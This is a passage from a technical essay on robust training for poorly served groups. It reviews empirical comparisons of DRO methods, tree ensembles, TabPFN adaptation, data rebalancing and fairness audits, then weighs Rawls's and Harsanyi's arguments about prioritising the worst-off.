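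The researchers trained more than 340,000 models. The robust methods were neural networks trained with CVaR, chi-square DRO, both versions of DORO, marginal DRO, group DRO and a related method. The tree ensembles, which included random forests and XGBoost, were not trained to protect groups. Yet on every dataset, the most accurate tree ensembles matched or exceeded the worst-group accuracy of the most accurate models of any other kind, within the margin of error. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost did significantly better than chi-square DRO and group DRO, both on average and in the worst group. DORO with CVaR reached a higher worst-group accuracy on the Adult income data, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the method achieved better average accuracy with other settings.

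Gardner and colleagues found that selecting the model with the lowest CVaR, a robust objective, instead of the most accurate model significantly reduced worst-group accuracy for chi-square DRO and group DRO. It made little difference for XGBoost. The reduction fits the theory in the section on classification, where a low robust loss did not imply a low error rate for any particular group. The median correlation between overall and worst-group accuracy was 0.87, so a developer without group labels could reasonably have picked the most accurate model.

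Trees were also much faster to train. On the largest dataset, training about 12,000 XGBoost models took one day on a single processor, or roughly 7 seconds per model. Training 3,250 chi-square models took 58 days of GPU time, or 26 minutes per model.

The study compares complete methods, so it cannot show what worst-case training would add to a tree ensemble. Gardner and colleagues think trees did well for small groups mainly because they suit tabular data in general. Switching from a neural network to XGBoost may therefore help a hidden group more than keeping the network and changing its objective.

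### Inferred groups in tabular foundation models

Neural networks have since caught up on tabular data. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many artificial tables. To classify a new row, it compares it with labelled examples and takes a weighted vote of their labels. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) adapts TabPFN to protect hidden groups. The method finds clusters within each class, as GEORGE does, and runs group DRO on them. Training changes only 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the total, which control how much weight each labelled example gets in the vote.

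In a simulation, two large groups made up 90% of the training data and two small groups made up the other 10%. Before adaptation, a typical member of a small group got 23% of its vote from examples in its own group, and afterwards it got 56%. For members of the large groups, the share fell from 97% to 64%.

The tests on real groups covered five datasets, with tasks such as predicting credit-card default, online purchases and long taxi rides, and census income data from three American states. Kim and colleagues trained and tuned their method without the true group labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and "Mean" is the average over groups, weighted equally.

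| Method | Five datasets, worst | Five datasets, mean | Census income, worst | Census income, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM network | 44.7 | 72.1 | 63.7 | 77.9 |
| XGBoost | 46.0 | 72.9 | 66.1 | 79.1 |
| CVaR | 45.6 | 69.1 | 66.4 | 76.1 |
| Chi-square DRO | 47.8 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 75.9 |
| GEORGE | 62.9 | 72.7 | 64.7 | 74.7 |
| TabPFN | 47.9 | 73.8 | 66.8 | 79.6 |
| TabPFN, inferred groups | 72.6 | 79.3 | 71.1 | 79.2 |
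| Group DRO, known groups | 71.8 | 76.5 | 78.0 | 79.8 |

CVaR and chi-square DRO did about as well as XGBoost in the worst group but had lower mean performance. Their figures come from an earlier paper, so the tuning may not have been the same. Inferring the groups worked far better. On the five datasets, it slightly beat group DRO with known groups, although group DRO used a different, weaker network.

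However, the gain looks larger than many people would expect from the word "group", because each group combines an attribute with the outcome, for example women with high incomes. If a model rarely predicts the less common outcome, everyone who has that outcome belongs to a group with low accuracy. In the shopping data, about 85% of sessions end without a purchase. Suppose that a classifier is right about 98% of these sessions and 60% of the others. Its mean accuracy over the two kinds of session, weighted equally, is 79%, and it classifies 92% of all sessions correctly. A second classifier that is right about 88% and 84% has a higher mean, 86%, but classifies only 87% of all sessions correctly. TabPFN's mean on these data rose from 80% to 86%, so its accuracy over all sessions may also have fallen, but Kim and colleagues do not report that figure.

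Giving the rarer class more weight when retraining TabPFN raised worst-group accuracy on the five datasets by only 0.4 points. This is little evidence against class imbalance as the explanation, because retraining without class weights had barely changed the model's accuracy either. Changing the threshold at which the model predicts the rarer class would be a more direct test.

In one state, Massachusetts, using inferred groups lowered worst-group accuracy from 77% to 71%, whereas the same procedure with the true groups raised it to 79%. The automatic rule chose two clusters per class. Using eight instead lowered worst-group accuracy on the five datasets from 73% to 61%.

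### Changing the data instead of the objective

Pfohl and colleagues concluded from their hospital study that developers may need more data from badly served patients, or measurements that make outcomes easier to predict. Duchi and Namkoong's digit experiments support this, since extra typewritten digits reduced errors more than DRO did. Developers can also change the data by balancing the groups, though *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that exact balance is often unnecessary.

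They study a simplified version of the Waterbirds problem in which normally distributed features reveal the bird's type and the background. Let $m_1$ measure how clearly the features reveal the type and $m_2$ how clearly they reveal the background. Let $\tau$ be the relative weight that the best linear classifier for the training mix puts on the background. If the two types are equally common and equally associated with their usual backgrounds, accuracy is

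$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + \tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - \tau m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

for birds on their usual and unusual backgrounds respectively, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $m_1 = m_2 = 2$ and four groups of equal size, the background says nothing about the bird, so $\tau = 0$ and accuracy is 92.1% in every group.

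If 90% of waterbirds are over water and 90% of landbirds are over land, the two unusual groups each make up 5% of the data. The classifier then uses the background, with $\tau$ at about 0.39, and its accuracy is 97% on the usual backgrounds and 79% on the unusual ones. If instead 90% of both types are over land, the two groups over water each make up 5%, but accuracy is still 92.1% everywhere because the background does not help to predict the type. The 79% accuracy in the first case therefore comes from the misleading correlation rather than from group size. This calculation assumes unlimited data; in practice, a small group also makes the classifier's estimates less precise.

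In this model no mix can beat the balanced one on balanced test data, but a tenth of the 117,649 mixes had an average accuracy across groups within about 0.3 points of the balanced mix. Pan and colleagues use the formulas to work out which groups to add data to first. They tested this method on images and online comments, starting from three mixes where the theory predicted a clear advantage over moving straight towards balance. The method gave higher worst-group accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 1 to 12 points. The advantage will probably be smaller from other starting mixes.

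How a developer rebalances also matters. In one experiment with 9,000 bird images, the four groups had between 28 and 6,404 images, and ERM's worst-group accuracy was 38%. Repeating images until all the groups were equally large left it at 37%. Discarding all but 454 images, in proportions that the theory recommended, raised it to 85%. This fits the earlier results on networks that fit all their training data, because a repeated image acts like a larger weight, while a discarded image no longer has to be fitted. (For plain balancing with 28 images per group, the paper gives an average accuracy across groups of 78% and a worst-group accuracy of 84%. An average cannot be lower than its smallest value, so at least one figure must be wrong.)

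The method needs a class label and an attribute label for every training example, to count the groups and decide what data to collect. It also uses each group's accuracy to estimate $m_1$ and $m_2$. It therefore can't direct a developer towards a group that nobody has recorded.

Pan and colleagues did not directly compare data allocation with a changed objective, because they wanted to keep the two effects separate. They found that group DRO worked better on bird images after they had adjusted the data mix. The tabular results of Kim and colleagues include a more direct comparison. One method, Fair-TabICL, leaves a foundation model unchanged and gives it labelled examples balanced across known groups. On the five datasets, it reached 72.0% in the worst group, compared with 71.8% for group DRO, and its mean was 4 points higher. On census income within states, group DRO was 2 points ahead in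 the worst group. The two methods use different networks, but the results give little reason to prefer a changed objective when a developer can balance the data.

Balancing did not generally help the patients in Pfohl and colleagues' study. The theory suggests this is because balancing corrects a misleading correlation between group and outcome, but cannot make an unpredictable outcome easier to predict. Without group labels, a developer can still balance the classes, as CRT does, or collect more data from everyone.

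### Text sources and human preferences

Developers of language models have used worst-group training mainly with groups that they know. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, treat the sources of pretraining text, such as Wikipedia, books and computer code, as the groups. They first train a small reference model on an initial mix of sources. A second small model then trains with group DRO, but its objective counts only the excess loss over the reference model:

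$$\min_\theta \max_\lambda \sum_d \lambda_d\, \mathbb{E}_d\big[\max\{\ell_\theta - \ell_{\text{ref}},\, 0\}\big]$$

Here $\lambda_d$ is the weight on source $d$, and the weights add up to 1. Subtracting the reference loss serves the same purpose as measuring regret. The weights are averaged over this run and used as the sampling proportions for a large model, which is then trained in the ordinary way. Using weights from 280-million-parameter models instead of the default mix of the Pile, a public dataset, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on a set of tasks by 6.5 points.

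This result concerns average accuracy on tasks, not how well the model serves any group of people. One source can contain many dialects, so a method that uses only source labels could miss a dialect that is rare in every source. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing the mix, including DoReMi, and found that none consistently beat drawing equally from each source on average performance. A method could still have improved performance on the source where the model did worst.

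Preference training comes closer to fairness between people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. A single reward model mostly reflects the majority. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), instead infers groups from the choices themselves. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best explains their choices, refits those models, and repeats. The language model $\pi$ then maximises the lowest expected reward:

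$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_u] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$, and the last term keeps the model close to its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The researchers report that the minority's win rate rose by more than 33% without harm to the majority. They constructed the groups for the experiments, for example by having one prefer positive film reviews and the other prefer short ones. Real preferences are unlikely to divide so neatly.

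Rewards are also hard to compare across groups. Adding 1 to all of one group's rewards leaves every predicted choice the same, but can change which group counts as worst off. A developer therefore has to put the reward models on a common scale before comparing groups.

Group Robust Preference Optimization, by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), avoids this problem because it has no separate reward model. (It shares the abbreviation GRPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization, an unrelated method.) It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers and gives more weight to groups whose choices the model predicts badly. Training depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so a constant added to both cancels out. The method requires known groups. In a test on international opinion surveys, with countries as the groups, it reduced the worst group's loss and narrowed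 the differences between groups. This supports worst-group training when a developer knows who gave each answer, but the paper does not test whether the method protects users whose group is unknown.

### Where robust training beat a tuned baseline

The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, from a strong ordinary model to label-free training. The ordinary model is the stronger of ERM and CRT where the study reports both. All methods were tuned without group labels.

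| Task | Source | Baseline | Change from robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients | Gourabathina and colleagues | ERM | CVaR −4.6, MARLA +0.9 |
| Intensive care | Gourabathina and colleagues | ERM | CVaR −33.8, MARLA +6.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Gourabathina and colleagues | CRT | CVaR −24.4, MARLA +0.7 |
| Toxic comments | Gourabathina and colleagues | CRT | CVaR −4.9, MARLA +3.8 |
| Eight tabular datasets | Gardner and colleagues | Tree ensembles | No significant gain |
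| Five tabular datasets | Kim and colleagues | TabPFN | Inferred groups +24.6 |
| Census income | Kim and colleagues | TabPFN | Inferred groups +4.3 |

The clear gains came from methods that look for a pattern in the features, not from reweighting individual losses. The largest gain was on groups defined partly by the outcome. When Gardner and colleagues defined groups by personal attributes alone, ordinary tree ensembles were hard to beat. The comparisons for MARLA and the TabPFN method come from the teams that proposed them, so independent tests could find smaller gains.

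The kind of shift matters too. If only the groups' shares change, the average error changes by at most the share of the population that moves between groups times the largest gap in group error. A lower worst-group error limits how far the average can rise. Recogniser A from the first section has an error rate of 4% for the majority and 30% for the minority. If the minority grew from 10% to 40% of users, the average error would rise by 0.3 × 26, or 7.8 percentage points.

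In other cases the relation between inputs and outcomes may also change. Kim and colleagues also trained models on census data from one state and tested them in another. CVaR's worst-group accuracy was 60.9%, below XGBoost's 64.3%, although the two had been about equal when trained and tested in the same state. TabPFN with inferred groups reached 68.3%, and a version that allows for shifts in the inputs and outcomes reached 71.9%.

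The makeup of a known group can change between training and use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species within a minority group of Waterbirds, and most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. Group DRO assumes that each group's training data still represent the group when the model is in use, so correct labels do not protect a group whose members have changed.

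## What can be promised to groups nobody recorded

The tests in the previous section used group labels to score models trained without them. A developer with no labels cannot run such tests and has only the upper bound that CVaR puts on the risk of every group with a share of at least $\alpha$. The bound does not cover smaller groups, and the developer cannot tell from the data how far below it the risk of the worst-served covered group is.

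### What the ceiling leaves out

The limit is weaker for groups whose share of the population, $s$, is below $\alpha$. If losses cannot be negative, such a group's risk can be up to $\alpha/s$ times the CVaR. With $\alpha = 5\%$, a group that makes up 1% of the population, or 10,000 people in a service with a million users, could have a risk five times the CVaR.

Whether the guarantee covers a group depends on the group's share of the data, which may be much lower than its share of society. Li and colleagues cite cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute, in which less than 5% of participants were non-white. A developer who trained on such data with $\alpha = 5\%$ would have no guarantee even for non-white patients as a whole.

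A group missing from the data gets no guarantee. Hashimoto and colleagues note that no algorithm can control the worst-group risk once a group has almost no chance of appearing in the sample. People who gave up on a speech recogniser before the company began saving recordings are one such group.

The ceiling does not promise equality either, because any gap between groups can exist beneath it.

### When the bound is close to the truth

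According to Hashimoto and colleagues, the bound is tighter when losses differ much more between groups than within them. The table shows why, using $\alpha = 0.2$ and a minority that makes up 20% of the population. In every row, the minority's risk is 1.00 and the majority's is 0.20.

| Minority's losses | Majority's losses | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | All 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Half 0, half 2 | All 0.2 | 1.10 |
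| All 1 | 90% at 0, 10% at 2 | 1.40 |

In the first row, the worst-off fifth is exactly the minority, so the bound equals the minority's risk. In the other rows, some members of the majority have higher losses than some members of the minority and replace them in the worst-off fifth. In the last row, these majority members make up 8% of the population, and each has a loss of 2, while the person they replace has a loss of 1. The bound therefore exceeds the minority's risk by 0.08 × (2 − 1) / 0.2 = 0.40.

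A well-served group often has a tail of high losses. Speakers with the most common accent sometimes mumble or record beside a busy road, and if there are many of them, a few bad recordings from each can make up much of the worst-off fraction.

Setting $\alpha$ too low makes the problem worse only when there is such a tail. At $\alpha = 0.08$, the bound in the first row is still 1.00, because everyone in the minority has the same loss. In the last row, the bound rises to 2.00, twice the minority's risk.

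### Identical data, different worst groups

A developer without labels cannot tell whether the bound is tight. In the population from earlier sections, 10% of people have a loss of 2, 10% have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. If this population consists of five groups of equal size, the worst-group risk is 1.5 when one group contains everyone with a loss of 1 or 2, but 0.3 when every group has the same mix of losses as the whole population.

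The two cases have the same inputs, outcomes and losses, and differ only in the missing group labels. Any procedure that uses only the unlabelled data must therefore give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 0.9 is wrong by 0.6 in either case, and any other estimate is wrong by more than that in one of them. More unlabelled data would not help, because it would also look the same in both cases.

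Every value between 0.3 and 1.5 is possible too. Suppose that a randomly chosen fraction $t$ of people belong to groups as in the first case, and everyone else belongs to a group at random. The groups are still equal in size, and the worst-group risk is

$$t \times 1.5 + (1-t) \times 0.3 = 0.3 + 1.2\,t$$

The worst-group risk is at least the average loss and, for groups of this size, at most the CVaR. So 1.5 is the lowest ceiling a developer can publish without risking that the true figure is higher.

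The same gap in knowledge affects the choice between models. Suppose a second model gives everyone a loss of 0.5. If the first model's losses fall on one group, switching to the second model cuts the worst-off group's loss from 1.5 to 0.5. If they are spread evenly, switching raises every group's loss from 0.3 to 0.5. The second model has the lower CVaR in both cases, so choosing by CVaR is cautious but may make all five groups worse off.

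Only labels or an assumption about how the groups differ can narrow the range. Marginal DRO and the methods that infer groups rely on such assumptions.

### What an audit can establish, and from which labels

An audit measures a finished model and does not require training a new one. All the audits below need outcomes, to show which predictions were wrong, and data that the developer did not use for training. They differ in the labels they require.

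| Audit | Group labels | Other information | Groups it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of individual losses | None | None | All with a share of at least $\alpha$ |
| Worst subpopulation by attributes | None | Chosen attributes, such as age or region | Those with a share of at least $\alpha$ that the attributes can define |
| Labelled sample | For everyone in the sample | None | Those with labels |
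| Proxy for membership | For a small sample, to measure the proxy's errors | Clues such as surname and address | Those the proxy can identify |
| Wasserstein audit of disparity | For everyone in the audit data | A measure of distance between people's features | Those with labels |

The audit by attributes, described in the section on noisy outcomes, ranks people by their predicted loss. Li and colleagues used it to compare four models that predict warfarin doses for 4,788 patients, with every recorded feature as an attribute. Linear regression did about as well as more complex models, even on the worst-off 5%. But for all four models, the loss on small subpopulations was up to six times the average.

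Their second test compared four neural networks that classify land use in satellite images. All four were about 60% accurate on images from the same period as the training data. The network with the best average loss had been trained to rely on features that work in every region. An audit by location, date and cloud cover instead favoured CLIP WiSE-FT, which started from a model trained on 400 million captioned images. On images from 2016 to 2018, which the audit had not used, CLIP WiSE-FT was right 56% of the time and the others 51% to 53%. On African images, it was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. The other three networks had all started from the same older image collection, so CLIP WiSE-FT's lead over them is closer to one successful prediction than to three.

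The result of such an audit depends on which attributes are listed. When Li and colleagues added the true land-use class to the list, the worst-case loss rose considerably. If the list includes all inputs and outcomes, the audit measures the CVaR of individual losses, which includes the effects of chance.

An auditor can also start from a limit on loss instead of a group share. In the population with losses of 0, 1 and 2, suppose the limit is 1 and the auditor uses individual losses. The CVaR is $0.3/\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ above 0.2, so it reaches the limit at $\alpha = 0.3$. The auditor can certify the model for every group that makes up at least 30% of the population.

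A few group labels can show which of two explanations is right, even when no amount of unlabelled data could. In the example with five groups, labels for 20 people from each would give standard errors of at most about 0.14, compared with a difference of 1.2 between the two explanations. But members of small groups are hard to find. If a group makes up 1% of users, a developer has to ask about 2,000 people to find 20 members, and must already know what to ask.

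Small samples also make the worst group look worse than it is. If 20 groups all have an error rate of 10% and the auditor tests 100 people from each, the highest measured rate will be about 16% on average. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) found that real test data could by chance severely overstate or understate a model's performance on a subgroup. Its proposed remedy, synthetic test data, gave estimates with smaller errors in the worst case. An auditor without synthetic data can identify the worst group on one sample and measure its error rate on another.

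A proxy is a guess at group membership from other information. Suppose a proxy identifies 70% of a minority's members and wrongly includes 10% of everyone else. Classifier A from the section on classification has an error rate of 30% for the minority, which is 20% of the population, and 5% for the majority. The people whom the proxy assigns to the minority have an error rate of 20.9%, and the rest have 6.9%, so the gap appears to be 14 points instead of 25. An auditor who knows the proxy's error rates can correct for this if the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's.

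The proxy's errors may well be related to the model's. The model may be more or less accurate for people with distinctive surnames than for other members of the same minority. If the model's error rate is 20% for the members the proxy finds and 53% for those it misses, the minority's average is still 30%, but the corrected gap is only about 10 points. Checking for this requires true labels for people the proxy missed as well as those it found.

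Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, start from the opposite situation, in which the auditor has trustworthy labels but doubts that the sample represents future users. They repeatedly drew 1,000 people from each of several datasets and found large variation in measures of group fairness, even when the model stayed the same. Their audit therefore reports the worst disparity over all distributions close to the data:

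$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{B}_\delta(\hat P)} \big|F(Q, \theta)\big|$$

Here $\hat P$ is the distribution of the audit data, and $F$ is a disparity, such as the difference between two groups' true-positive rates. The Wasserstein ball $\mathcal{B}_\delta(\hat P)$ contains the distributions that can be reached by moving people's features a limited distance while keeping their group labels and outcomes fixed. In the strictest version of the limit, nobody's features can move by more than $\delta$. Suppose a lender approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in both groups, so the measured disparity is zero. If moves of that size could lower the approval rate to 75% in one group and raise it to 90% in the other, the worst-case disparity is 15 percentage points.

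This audit can show a lender that apparent parity is fragile, but it cannot find a group that is missing from the labels. It also keeps each group's share fixed, so it does not cover cases where a group grows or shrinks.

### Rawls's case for the worst-off

Even a perfect audit would not show why the worst-off should have priority. The best-known argument comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971). Rawls asks what principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or aims in life. They cannot estimate their chances of being rich or poor. The choice will shape their whole lives, so a bad outcome could be intolerable, while gains above a secure minimum matter less to them.

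Rawls concludes that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. They would then adopt the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if these bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. He adds that people must be able to keep the agreement afterwards, which is hard if those with least are asked to accept even less so that others can have more. Hashimoto and colleagues raise a commercial version of this concern, that badly served users may leave.

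### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached the opposite conclusion. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he objects to the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome. He imagines someone in New York who must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, which might crash. Under maximin, the person should take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. In his view, following the rule amounts to treating the worst outcome as nearly certain.

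Harsanyi argues that the difference principle has the same fault. In his example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the principle, the second patient gets the drug because they are worse off, although the first would benefit far more. Harsanyi proposes that people behind the veil of ignorance should assume an equal chance of being anyone, which would lead them to choose the society with the highest average welfare.

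The level $\alpha$ in CVaR sets how far the objective moves from average loss towards worst-case loss. Someone with an equal chance of being any user would minimise the average loss, as ERM does, if the loss measures harm correctly. Someone certain to be in the worst-off fifth, whichever model is chosen, would minimise CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, only the worst-off person counts.

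The objection therefore applies to CVaR at any level below 1. Suppose that a tenth of users have a loss of 2.00 and everyone else has a loss of 0.10. A change to the model would lower the loss of the worst-off tenth to 1.99 and raise everyone else's to 1.90. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the change would reduce CVaR from 2.00 to 1.99, although the average loss would rise from 0.29 to 1.91. Li and colleagues describe a more moderate measure, a weighted sum of the average loss and CVaR. With equal weights, it would rise from 1.1 to 1.9, so a developer who used it would reject the change. This measure still gives the worst-off extra weight, but increases in other people's losses can outweigh a tiny gain for the worst-off.

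Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that his standard of equity and the maximin rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the first do not depend on the second. He also called maximin "a macro not a micro principle", unsuited to deciding how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi answered in a postscript that the size of the problem makes no difference, since a health service faces the antibiotic question for hundreds of thousands of people. He accepted maximin as a practical approximation for setting taxes, though, because it requires fewer comparisons of how much different people would gain.

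The dispute is partly about how to choose under uncertainty. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown. Three of them (equal probabilities, maximin and minimax regret) have counterparts among the training methods in earlier sections. But according to Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Rawls and Harsanyi also start from different moral ideals. Rawls's model expresses autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's welfare. The right $\alpha$ depends on which ideal one accepts, so it cannot be derived mathematically.

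Rawls's reply also limits how far his theory can support worst-case training. His principles concern the main institutions of a society, which shape people's prospects over a lifetime. A national credit scoring system might count as part of those institutions, but a speech recogniser probably would not. Hashimoto and colleagues take the difference principle well beyond Rawls's own use of it when they treat predictive accuracy as the resource to distribute, though they call their work a direct application of Rawls.

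### Whether the worst-off fraction has a claim

Rawls's least advantaged are people with poor prospects in life. Shenoy and Martin set out his principle for a society divided into economic classes, each with a representative member. The worst-off fraction in CVaR consists of everyone with a high loss on one task under one model. In a credit model, it may include a rich customer with unusual spending habits and leave out a poor one whose repayments are easy to predict. Its membership changes with the model, and the members may have nothing else in common. Some are there only because of bad luck or a typing error. Giving them priority could reduce accuracy for people who are worse off in every other way. On this view, the fraction is only a collection of errors, and belonging to it does not in itself give anyone a claim to priority.

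The fraction with the highest losses arguably does not need a claim of its own, because lowering its average loss lowers the upper limit on the average loss of every group above the minimum size, including unrecorded groups that do have a claim. Official categories reflect what earlier administrators thought worth asking about, so limiting protection to those categories would exclude the people researchers developed these methods to help. A person can also have a complaint without belonging to a recognised group. If a speech recogniser misunderstands her every day, her grievance is the same whether or not linguists have a name for her accent.

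This answer is convincing where high losses persist. Someone a model serves badly every time has a stronger claim than someone who received one wrong prediction, but CVaR treats them alike if it measures only one prediction from each. A developer can better capture this difference by averaging each user's loss over many uses, or by averaging over outcomes for similar people, as marginal DRO does. The objection is stronger for one-off predictions of noisy outcomes, such as reoffending, because the ceiling may be high mainly by chance and lowering it may not help any group with a claim.

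### Equality by making some people worse off

A developer can achieve parity between groups by making the better-off group worse off, with no benefit to anyone else. A ceiling on loss partly avoids this problem, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls "levelling down". The paper's example is a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can first reclassify uncertain Black patients as high-risk, which finds more cancers but also produces more false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk.

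Suppose the system initially finds 90% of future cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients, and the first step raises the rate for Black patients to 80%. Lowering the rate for white patients to 80% would then achieve parity. The system would miss another 100 cancers for every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and it would find no additional cancers in Black patients.

Parity rules allow this because they require two rates to match without setting the level. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. The way to satisfy it with the least loss of accuracy is to change the predictions the model is least confident about, and both groups have some of these. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. On income data, FairLearn narrowed the gap between men and women on three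 different measures, each time by raising one sex's rate and lowering the other's. An example from IBM's toolkit showed the same pattern. Standard reports give only the size of the gap, so a reader cannot see that one group is worse off.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can sometimes be right. A college might cut privileges for its men's sports teams if it cannot afford to extend them to women's teams. To support same-sex couples, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing all marriage licences until the state resolved whether they could marry. But such justifications rarely apply to prediction errors, because an accurate cancer prediction for one patient does not use up anything that another patient needs.

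Minimising the worst-group risk neither encourages nor forbids the second step in the cancer example, since the worst group's rate is 80% with or without it. CVaR likewise ignores losses below its threshold, so two models can tie even if one is worse for most people. Rawls's stricter version of the difference principle, which Harsanyi describes in a note, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off, then the third-worst-off, and so on. Adding some weight on the average loss would also rule out the harmful step.

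Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group instead of parity, such as finding at least 85% of cancers in each. A group that already exceeds the minimum can stay there. Reaching the minimum may reduce overall accuracy more than parity does, because the developer has to change predictions the model is more confident about. Enforcing the minimum also requires group labels. The nearest equivalent without labels is to certify a maximum loss for all groups above some size, as described above.

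Worst-case training can still unintentionally harm some people without benefiting anyone. On the COMPAS data, joint DRO raised the error of the worse-served group in all seven comparisons, so any losses to other people did not help those groups. The researchers could see this because they had the group labels. A developer without them might see only that the average error had risen and the CVaR of the training loss had fallen, and could not tell whether the majority's loss had helped a minority or nobody.
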